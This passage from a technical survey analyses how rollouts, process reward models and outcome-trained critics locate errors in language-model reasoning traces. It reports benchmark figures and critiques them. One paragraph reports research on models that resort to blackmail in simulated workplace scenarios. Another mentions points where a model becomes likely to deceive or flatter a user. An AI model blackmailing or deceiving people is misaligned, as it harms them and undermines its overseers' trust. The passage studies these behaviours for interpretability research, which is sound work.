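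In the densest version of the method, every token takes the label of its whole trace, so the sound tokens before an error count as bad too. The critic can still locate errors because it reads from left to right. Its best prediction $D_t$ at token $t$ is roughly the share of good traces among all training traces that begin in the same way, and the reward is

$$r_t = \log\frac{D_t}{1-D_t}.$$

An opening that occurs equally often in good and bad traces has a reward of 0. If the next token is a mistake, and 19 out of 20 traces that contain it are bad, the reward falls to $\log(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.9. The reward therefore reflects everything written so far, much as a success probability does, and the drop from one token to the next indicates where the error is.

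To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took GSM8K solutions with correct answers and altered one number or operator in the reasoning, leaving the final answer unchanged. A guess counts as a hit if it lies within one token of the alteration (Hit@1) or within seven (Hit@7). They also tested critics that give one score per block of 15 tokens, for which Hit@1 and Hit@7 are the same. The chance rates in brackets are the reported hit rates minus their reported gains over chance.

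| Model used as critic | Every token scored, Hit@1 | Every token scored, Hit@7 | One score per 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of "up to 86.1%", but with blocks of 15 tokens, a random guess succeeds more than half the time. One way to correct for this is to measure how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy each critic closes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the critic closes 61%, 71% and 68% of the gap across the three columns, so the version with the highest hit rate is not the best by this measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 41%, 34% and 28%, which reverses the order of the raw hit rates. The most informative result is probably the 65.8% hit rate within one token,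 compared with 12.1% by chance.

An accuracy of 12% is high for random guessing. In a 100-token solution, a uniformly random guess would land within one token of the error about 3% of the time. Either the solutions were very short, or the random guesses were already weighted towards likely error locations.

### Familiar errors and false alarms

The test used kinds of error that the critic was trained on, including altered numbers and flipped operators, so the hit rates measure how well it recognises them in new solutions. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. When a model makes a mistake, the wrong token was usually fairly probable in its context, whereas a random alteration often produces a token that even a plain language model would probably give a low probability. Fanconi and colleagues compare their rule with chance, so it is unclear how well simply flagging improbable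 tokens would do.

For errors that models made themselves, the only evidence is examples, with no count of how often the reward located the error. In one example, the reward stays positive over the correct steps and drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is right, since two thirds of 12 is 8, so the mistake is presumably in applying this calculation to the problem. That kind of mistake is harder to detect than a miscalculation, but one example can't show how often the critic detects it.

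A more serious limitation for practical use is that the rule flags a mistake in every trace, even those without errors, because some fall is always the largest. Every trace in the test contained an error, so the hit rates don't measure false alarms. Avoiding false alarms requires a minimum size of fall, but a minimum high enough to exclude error-free traces will also miss some errors. The problem should be worse in long traces, because random dips have many more chances over 20,000 tokens to exceed the fall at the mistake.

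Scoring every token also tended to make training worse. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the problems after training with one score at the end of each trace, 78.8% with one score per 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. Training it only to imitate the experts gave 70.1%. Scoring every token was also the worst of the three options for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but for Qwen3-4B it did about as well as the others. Fanconi and colleagues argue that training suffers because scoring every token amplifies the critic's misclassifications and makes the reward noisier.

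This is weaker evidence against the locations than it may seem, because a reward can be a bad training signal and still contain useful information about where a trace went wrong. Their training averages the token rewards over a trace and gives every token the same credit, so it never directly uses where the reward falls. The dense critic could also still rank solutions, since picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised the accuracy of the poorly trained Qwen2.5-7B model from 38.4% to 55.7%.

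### A critic that sees the whole answer

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, ran similar tests on a flow language model. This kind of model starts with random noise at every position, refines all positions together over a few dozen steps instead of writing from left to right, and then turns the result into tokens. They trained a critic to predict, at every position, whether the whole answer would pass an automatic check.

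They then corrupted one token in correct solutions to four kinds of puzzle and looked for the position where the reading fell most.

| Puzzle | Largest fall is at the corrupted token | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 11–22% | 1.2% |
| Knights and Knaves (who lies and who tells the truth) | 23–30% | 6.5% |
| Countdown (reach a target with given numbers) | 8–61% | 3.7% |
| Game24 (reach 24 with four numbers) | 13–26% | 5.6% |

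In Sudoku grids where the model had made its own mistakes, the position with the lowest reward was wrong 62–65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random position. The rewards therefore give some information about where mistakes are, although in most of these tests the largest drop was not at the corrupted token.

The critic's design helps explain why. The critic can use the entire answer when scoring each position, and its training target is the same at every position. Han and colleagues show that the ideal critic under this training gives every position the same score, which is the probability that the whole answer succeeds. These scores would predict the outcome as well as possible but would not show where an error is. A critic that reads from left to right has an advantage here, because its score before the error cannot depend on the error.

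Further measurements fit this explanation. Across all Sudoku grids, the readings separated right cells from wrong ones well, but mostly because they were low everywhere in failed grids. Within failed grids, a right cell had a higher reading than a wrong one only 56–63% of the time, where chance is 50%. On Countdown, late in the process, the critic could pick a successful attempt out of a mixed group of eight almost every time, but its readings scored only 0.47 at separating sound steps from faulty ones, where chance is 0.5. A critic can therefore predict the outcome almost perfectly and still be useless for finding the faulty part of the text. Han and colleagues write that the Game24 readings are "not a step verifier".

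### Planted errors of many kinds

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, planted more varied errors and also measured false alarms. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human step judgements, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce a particular kind of flaw. The flaws include steps that contradict one another, theorems applied outside their domain, confident false claims, missing conditions, deliberately deceptive statements, and redundant or circular steps. Another category contains alternative correct solutions.

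The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps. The average solution has 13.4 steps, about two of them faulty, and the first error comes at around the eighth step. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. The overall measure, PRMScore, combines a score for recognising sound steps with one for recognising faulty steps.

The PRMs averaged 57.7, compared with 83.8 for people and 50 for random guessing. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, and the one from *Math-Shepherd*, which learned from rollout labels, scored 47.0. Some PRMs accepted most steps, whether sound or faulty. ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of the sound steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B correctly judged 95.0% and 13.0%.

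PRMScore measures more than the ability to find mistakes. PRMs did worst on redundant and circular steps, averaging 51.7, against 60.0 for the categories that test whether steps are true and consistent. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM that accepts it may be doing what its developers trained it to do. Several PRMs, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, also detected faulty steps more easily when they came later in the solution.

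Song and colleagues also had the PRMs choose the best of eight answers to each problem, which is a common way to evaluate step scores. The PRMs' accuracy on this task had almost no correlation with their PRMScore (a rank correlation of −0.05). The *Math-Shepherd* PRM chose correctly 74.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 73.4%, although Qwen's PRMScore was 18.5 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also found that rollout labels led to slightly better choices among answers than human labels did, but much worse detection of errors. Success at choosing answers is therefore poor evidence that a score can locate mistakes.

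### Errors that models made themselves

The planted errors in these tests came from a program or from GPT-4o. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, with no planted errors. The problems come from GSM8K, the MATH competition dataset, and two sets with Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The task, first-error detection, is to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

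Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled the solutions, with access to the reference solutions. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three annotators had to agree on which step contained the first error. If the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three had agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained. Even experts therefore find the first error hard to locate, and the benchmark leaves out the most disputed cases.

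Zheng and colleagues compute one accuracy, $a$, on faulty solutions, where only the exact step counts, and another, $b$, on sound solutions, where the scorer must report no error. They combine the two in an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A scorer that finds 4% of the errors and recognizes 95% of the correct solutions gets 7.7, although the ordinary average is almost 50. The largest-fall rule in R-AIRL would get 0, however well it located errors, because it never reports that a solution is correct.

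A PRM locates a mistake at the first step it classifies as incorrect. If it produces a score rather than a yes-or-no judgement, someone has to choose the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For Skywork's PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and used it on the other problem sets too. Choosing the best threshold for each set separately raised the F1 of Skywork-PRM-7B on OlympiadBench only from 22.9 to 27.1, so the choice of threshold explains little of its weakness there.

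The table combines F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025 with scores from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, April 2026).

| Scorer | What it learned from | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollout labels that a judge model confirmed | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollout labels that a judge model confirmed | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
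| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Zhang and colleagues' rollouts | Rollout labels | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *Math-Shepherd* data | Rollout labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Temporally coherent reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Right or wrong final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
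| Implicit reward (DPO), Llama-3.1-8B | Right or wrong final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, applied after each step | Judgements of whole solutions | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |

PRMs can therefore be good at finding natural errors if their training labels are good. However, o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted only to find the first error, had reached 87.9 by the end of 2024. The solutions were short, averaging five to nine steps, so the results may not carry over to traces of thousands of tokens in which a model tries out ideas and abandons them.

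### Why rollout labels miss the first error

On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels gave a higher F1 than human labels (74.0 against 68.2), but they did much worse on harder problems. F1 here combines the share of first errors the PRM finds with the share of correct solutions in which it reports no mistake. On OlympiadBench, these shares were 12.7% and 41.3% for the PRM trained on rollout labels, and 35.7% and 87.3% for the same base model trained on human labels.

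The false alarms may come from the training labels. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model solves it only once in twenty attempts. Even after a correct first step, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 0.66, so the step's hard label will probably be "wrong". Zhang and colleagues drop all steps after the first one with that label, which leaves a training example with a correct first step labelled as the mistake.

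Rollout labels also miss real errors, as they often would at S3 in the ticket trace, and they miss more as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had a correct final answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A successful rollout on the hardest problems is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

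Zhang and colleagues looked separately at solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error 1.2% of the time, one trained on human labels 28.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 64.5%. One would expect hard labels to cause the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's near-total failure.

The balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on the problems and on the model that does the rollouts. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions and found 4.0% of the errors. The PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions and found 12.1% of the errors. Zheng and colleagues add that rollout labels from one model may be wrong for steps that another model wrote.

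Using 3 million examples, Zhang and colleagues varied how many of eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to count as correct, from one to seven. The results got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter rule presumably rejects more false steps, but on hard problems it also rejects more sound ones.

Filtering the rollout labels with a judge model worked much better, and produced the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models at the top of the table. A judge can reject a false step that happened to lead to the right answer, and it can accept a sound step from which every rollout failed. The 7B version scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the model of the same size trained on human labels. The human labels were fewer and covered only MATH problems, so the gap may not be due to label quality alone. Still, the result shows that rollouts can help produce a good detector if something else checks the step labels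 they produce.

### Locating errors from final outcomes alone

Outcome labels are far cheaper than step labels, so several groups have tried to use them to find the first error in a trace. This is possible in principle because, among many traces that begin in similar ways, those that contain a particular mistake will fail more often. A model that predicts the outcome from an unfinished trace can learn this pattern.

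Ordinary reward models don't learn to give meaningful scores at earlier tokens, because their training uses only the output at the last token. Nikulkov tested how often these models gave the better of two responses a higher score. At the last token, they were right 84–94% of the time. Halfway through the responses, they were right only 48–60% of the time, depending on the model, and most were close to chance.

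Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two penalties to the usual training. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ the output after the last token, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2,\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k\ge 1}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2.$$

The lookahead penalty pulls every earlier output towards the final score. Each output is computed without seeing the rest of the text, so this penalty is smallest when the output equals the average final score over the possible continuations. The smoothness penalty pulls each output towards the next one, which reduces jumps at tokens that add no information. For both penalties, training treats the later output as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalties by making the final score less accurate.

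These penalties correspond to the two standard ways of training a value function in reinforcement learning, so the difference $r_k-r_{k-1}$ is the counterpart of the advantage, with the final reward score in place of success. Accuracy halfway through the responses rose from 52.0% to 74.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 60.1% to 88.9% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy at the last token hardly changed. In a separate test, Nikulkov found that the intermediate outputs still only approximated the expected final score.

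In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 where it should give 8. An ordinary reward model's outputs are noisy throughout. The new model's output falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the remaining numbers, which are correct. This recovery is reasonable if the output forecasts the final score, but would be wrong if it recorded whether the text contains an error. Jia and colleagues' labels instead stay negative from the first error onwards.

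For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version on mathematical solutions with labels for the final answer only. It averaged an F1 of 44.9, slightly higher than the 43.2 and 42.8 of two implicit-reward models trained on the same underlying data. Most of the advantage comes from OlympiadBench, and one of the implicit-reward models did better on GSM8K. ABC, another outcome-based method, scored only 24.7. How the reward is constructed clearly matters, but the similar results of the best two approaches suggest that the outcome labels may be the main limit on accuracy.

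An ordinary outcome model can also produce step scores without further training. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B score each solution up to the end of every step, treating each fragment as a complete solution. This gave an F1 of 38.9, higher than several PRMs trained on rollout labels. In the same comparison, two public 7B models based on the implicit reward, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, scored about 31. The results for implicit rewards therefore vary a good deal with the training data and the base model.

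All of these methods score well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5. That model started from one specialised in mathematics, while Nikulkov's started from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

Even with a perfect forecast of success, two further obstacles would remain, and the first is choosing a threshold. In the ticket trace, a threshold of 0.3 on the success probability picks out S3, the first false statement, but a threshold of 0.5 picks out S2. On a problem that the model solves one time in five, a sound solution may begin at about 0.2, so both thresholds would reject its first step. Looking for the largest fall in probability avoids this dependence on the problem's difficulty, but this method also needs a threshold to report that a solution contains no error.

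The other obstacle is that some errors don't affect the final answer. This happens in 3% of the faulty solutions from GSM8K, 16% of those from MATH, 24% from OlympiadBench and 34% from Omni-MATH. An outcome label then trains the model to treat the faulty solution as good. This probably contributes to the decline in Nikulkov's scores from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH. It can't be the only cause, because the PRM with human step labels also declined over the same four sets, from 68.2 to 44.3.

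## Is the token that makes failure likely the same as the mistake?

Scores learned from final outcomes estimate how likely the model is to succeed. With enough computation, researchers can measure this directly with rollouts, the usual reference standard for scores that take less computation. Rollouts also show that in most of the failed traces where people have marked the mistake, success does not become unlikely at the mistake itself.

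### With and without a token

The simplest comparison is between the success probability just before a token and just after it. A second option is to compare continuations that keep the token with continuations in which the model has to write something else there. The results differ because the model might have written the same token anyway, so the success probability before the token already includes part of its effect. If the model writes token $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, then

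$$V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{with}} = \big(1-\pi(a)\big)\big(V_{\text{without}} - V_{\text{with}}\big).$$

In the ticket trace, the model writes the incorrect number 30 with probability 5/8. The probability of success is 0.45 before the number, 0.15 after 30 and 0.95 after the correct 36. Writing 30 lowers the probability of success by 0.30, but leaves it 0.80 lower than writing 36 would. If the model wrote 30 with probability 0.99, the difference between the two outcomes would still be 0.80, but the drop would be only 0.008. Looking for drops therefore misses the mistakes that a model is almost sure to make.

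### Pivotal and critical tokens

Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, used rollouts to produce training data for Phi-4, a Microsoft language model. They call a token pivotal if it changes the probability of success sharply, by at least 0.2 in their main illustration. To avoid measuring every token, their search compares this probability at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the difference is below the threshold, the search discards the stretch. Otherwise it halves the stretch and repeats the comparison on each half, until only single tokens remain. The search can miss a pivotal token that lowers the probability if a rise elsewhere in the same stretch cancels the drop.

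In the illustration, GPT-4o solves a competition problem on which it starts with a 0.31 chance of success. It writes "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had a probability of 0.66, and this lucky choice makes success likely. Later it writes a token that had a probability of 0.12, and success becomes doubtful again. Many other improbable tokens in the solution make little difference, so a search for improbable tokens would not have singled out the pivotal ones.

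Abdin and colleagues point out that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of their examples, the model can remove the fractions from an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies, so the token that begins the other method lowers the chance of success without being an error.

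In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) define the critical token of a failed trace as the first token after which all 64 rollouts fail and the success rate stays below 5% at every later position. They compared this token with the one human annotators had marked as the error in 100 failed traces on GSM8K problems and 100 on MATH problems, all by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

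| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| At the error | 35 | 13 |
| Before the error | 33 | 56 |
| After the error | 32 | 31 |

Even for calculation errors, the critical token differed from the mistake in 34 of 60 traces on GSM8K and 43 of 54 on MATH. When the critical token comes before the error, the model was usually already following an approach that would fail. In one trace, no continuation reaches the right answer after the model writes "owed", but continuations often do if it writes "paid" instead. When the critical token comes after the error, the model presumably could still have corrected the error up to that point. These counts treat neighbouring tokens as different, so some mismatches may be small.

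Lin and colleagues found a critical token in almost every failed trace, which they take as evidence that such tokens exist. But this result is close to guaranteed, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer has to lose its last chance of success somewhere. Their replacement experiment is more informative. When they forced the model to write a different token at that position, about 30% of the continuations succeeded, so the token mattered. By the formula above, the average success probability just before the critical token was at most about 0.30. Many of these traces had probably become likely to fail well before that token.

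### Sentences that steer the trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten MATH problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

For each sentence $S_i$ they sampled 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. In the second group the model often writes the same thing in other words, which tells us nothing about the sentence's effect. They therefore kept only the rollouts whose new sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers,

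$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the answer with the sentence and $A'$ the answer without it.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier steps were more important than sentences that calculate. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces the model to answer at once, gave the opposite ranking because a calculation changes the answer the model can give immediately. But if the model was going to do that calculation anyway, the sentence that committed it to the approach had more influence on the result.

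One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because a 6 in base 16 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. The thirteenth sentence of the trace is a proposal to calculate the decimal value instead, which eventually exposes the error. Without that sentence, the model usually ends with a wrong answer. The most important sentence in the trace is thus a good decision that came after the mistake. Importance is measured here by a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the measure alone does not distinguish helpful sentences from harmful ones. In a post about the paper, Bogdan and Macar add that people often fail to identify the most important sentence just by reading a trace.

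Removing a sentence does not always remove its content, since the model may make the same point a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out of the trace. They studied simulated workplace scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. By the original measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the content never returned, planning sentences stood out as important. They also inserted sentences to discourage the behaviour. Handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects, while sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger ones. An edit the model would never have written is therefore a poor test of what a sentence contributes.

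Some failures have no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied progressively longer openings of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers after each opening. The share of answers that matched the hint usually grew gradually along the trace. A search for the largest change would have returned one sentence in each trace, but that sentence would have accounted for only a small part of the failure. Researchers also use rollouts to find commitment points, after which a model is likely to agree with a user or deceive them. Those points may also account for only a small part of the behaviour.

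### The cliff-token study

Ko and colleagues measured success after every token. They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The problems were 100 school-level word problems from GSM1K, 100 problems from MATH500, and all 30 from AIME 2025. Each model wrote one trace per problem, for a total of 1,610. The researchers then sampled 64 rollouts from each token position, and stopped early if success stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

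Running the rollouts took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. The computation grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more positions and each rollout from an early position is longer. A trace of $T$ tokens with $N$ rollouts per position requires about $NT^2/2$ generated tokens, or 32 million for a trace of 1,000 tokens with 64 rollouts per position.

A cliff token is one at which the estimated success probability $\hat p$ falls by more than a threshold that allows for sampling error:

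$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t > 0.1+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t,\qquad \mathrm{SE}_t=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}.$$

In one trace the estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31+0.34\times0.66}{64}}\approx 0.083,$$

so the threshold is $0.1+1.645\times0.083\approx0.236$. The fall is 0.35, and the token counts as a cliff.

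That trace is a Qwen3-4B solution to the first AIME problem. Success later falls from 0.44 to 0.16 at a second cliff. The model then writes "But wait" and corrects its arithmetic, and success rises to 0.80. The trace ends with the right answer. The mistake was a miscalculated value, 443, and neither cliff is at that number. This is only one case, so we can't infer from it how often cliffs and mistakes coincide.

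Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 358 traces. Of these traces, 47.2% had more than one cliff and 32.4% still ended with the correct answer. To test whether cliffs matter, they took the failed traces that contained one and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 23% from after it, a difference of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 50). In 86% of these traces, at least one of 64 continuations from after the token succeeded, so a correct answer was usually still possible.

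Deleting the first cliff also led to more successes than deleting the critical token in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and problem set that allowed a comparison. This is not very surprising, because critical tokens by definition come at the end of the decline, and restarting a failed trace earlier usually gives the model a better chance.

### Falls that are not mistakes, and mistakes without a fall

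Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that a model's chance of success often falls and recovers even in traces that end correctly. They estimated this chance from 128 rollouts per point on AIME 2024 problems. Depending on the model, it rose without a substantial fall in only 15–45% of the correct traces. They attribute many of the sharp falls to tangents, where the model follows an approach that looks promising but doesn't lead to a solution. A tangent can lower the chance of success without containing a false statement.

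The chance of success can also stay flat through bad reasoning. In 20% of the correct traces by Qwen2.5-1.5B, it stayed near zero until the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues connect these late jumps with guessing, since the model gives the right answer without relying on what it has written. Earlier mistakes in such a trace cause no visible fall because the chance of success is already near zero. The same happens on problems that are too hard for the model. In the cliff-token study, a cliff is possible only once the chance of success is at least about 0.18, and more than half of the failed traces by the smallest Llama model never reached that level. On AIME 2025, only 11 failed traces across all seven models contained a cliff.

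### Cliffs at tokens the model was certain to write

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types. A deterministic cliff is a token that was the model's first choice with a probability of at least 99%. An uncertain cliff was also the first choice, but other tokens had a real chance of being chosen. A sampled-off cliff was not the first choice but was picked by random sampling. The table gives the success rates before and after the first cliff in failed traces, and each type's share of all of a model's cliffs. The success rates in each entry are based on 4 to 31 traces.

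| Model | GSM1K, before and after | MATH500, before and after | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43, 0.28 | 0.45, 0.34 | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38, 0.36 | 0.58, 0.43 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.31 | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60, 0.23 | 0.54, 0.27 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.15 | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% |
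| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52, 0.20 | 0.43, 0.23 | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.39 | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% |

Cliffs look real when they fall on tokens that were not the model's first choice. Such tokens make up only 3–5% of all tokens but 18–62% of the cliffs. Replacing 17 of these cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces with the model's first choice raised success in 15 cases.

Deterministic cliffs are harder to accept. By the formula at the start of this section, a token with probability 0.99 can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01, but a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. The true drop should be zero, because the models sampled only from their most likely tokens, which together made up 80–95% of the probability. A token with probability 0.99 was therefore the only one they could choose, so rollouts from just before it and just after it follow the same distribution.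 These cliffs must be due to chance unless something else differed between the two sets of rollouts.

A study that tests every token will find some cliffs by chance. If the true success probability is 0.5 both before and after a token, two sets of 64 rollouts will differ by enough to count as a cliff about 3 times in 1,000, so a few hundred tokens with probabilities near 0.5 will produce about one false cliff. If false cliffs fall on deterministic and uncertain tokens in proportion to how common each type is, the number of cliffs at deterministic tokens implies that roughly 290 of the 709 cliffs are false. The estimated false share is about an eighth for Llama-3.2-1B and more than two thirds for Qwen3-8B.

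This would explain why the fresh rollouts show large falls for the Llama models and much smaller ones for Gemma and the larger Qwen models. It may also explain why Ko and colleagues found only 41% of the cliffs when, to save compute, they compared success only at every fourth token. They suggest that success often recovers within a few tokens, but an estimate that is low by chance would also be followed by an apparent recovery. Because false cliffs can occur in any trace, the finding that a third of traces with a cliff still end correctly probably overstates how often models recover from a real one.

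A stricter rule would be safer because chance would produce very few of the cliffs it identifies. Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of cliffs from 709 to 202. Ko and colleagues rejected the higher threshold because it missed many tokens that clearly triggered failure. None of this undermines their main result for the Llama models, which rests on new rollouts that they did not use to select the cliffs.

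### Replaying the same trace twice

Rollouts depend on returning the model to the state it was in when it wrote a token, usually by giving it the text up to that point as a new prompt. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that this restores the state only approximately. The processor adds numbers in a different order when it processes a whole text at once than when it generates the text token by token, and the order also depends on which other requests it is handling. This changes the rounding errors, which in turn changes the probabilities of the next token.

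Matteson tested tokens on GSM8K problems where the model's second choice was at least 37% as likely as its first. For each token, Matteson sampled $K$ continuations with the original token and $K$ with the alternative, and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. This was done in three passes with the same random seeds. The first pass continued from the model's stored internal state. The second repeated the first exactly, to measure how much the estimates vary when nothing changes. The third fed the text through the model again.

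In the main configuration, with $K=4$, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) for 33.8% of the tokens, compared with 15.1% for the exact repeat. Across six configurations and three models, the rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than with the exact repeat, which changed the sign for 9–23% of tokens. These rates exclude tokens whose credit was zero in every pass. Choosing the tokens more strictly reduces the gap to 7 to 21 points.

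Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value. At most 6.2% of tokens switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse. The changes also averaged out to about zero, so re-feeding has little effect on averages over many tokens. It matters more for singling out particular tokens. Matteson selected the tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction on each pass, then measured overlap as the number of tokens selected in both passes divided by the number selected in either. In the main configuration, the overlap with the first pass was 0.84 for the exact repeat and 0.68 for re-feeding. For Phi-4-mini, the overlaps were 0.63 and 0.34.

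Software whose rounding does not depend on the order or grouping of requests removed the effect, and all three passes gave identical results. Matteson recommends using such software or continuing from the stored state. Matteson develops a tool for storing such states and discloses this as a conflict of interest, but the experiments did not use the tool.

The effect is this large because a tiny change in probability can flip one sampled word, which changes the rest of the continuation. Re-feeding therefore acts partly like drawing a new sample. With four continuations for each token and success near one half, the standard error of the credit is about 0.35, so a new sample will often change the credit's sign. Exact replay makes the estimate reproducible but no more accurate, because it repeats the same few continuations and therefore the same error. More continuations would reduce that error.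 With 64 of them and a threshold that allows for sampling error, as in the cliff-token study, re-feeding is probably a minor problem compared with testing so many positions.

### Measuring steps instead of tokens

He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, argue that rollouts should measure whole reasoning steps. Part of their argument is statistical. To tell whether a change $\Delta$ in success is positive or negative, with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$, it is enough to sample

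$$N \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

rollouts before and after it. For a change of 0.30 and a 5% chance of error, that is 82 rollouts. Now suppose that the step has ten tokens and that each contributes 0.03. Detecting the effect of one token takes about 8,200 rollouts, a hundred times as many, and there are ten tokens to test. In general, a step of $m$ tokens costs $m^2$ times as much per token and $m^3$ times as much altogether.

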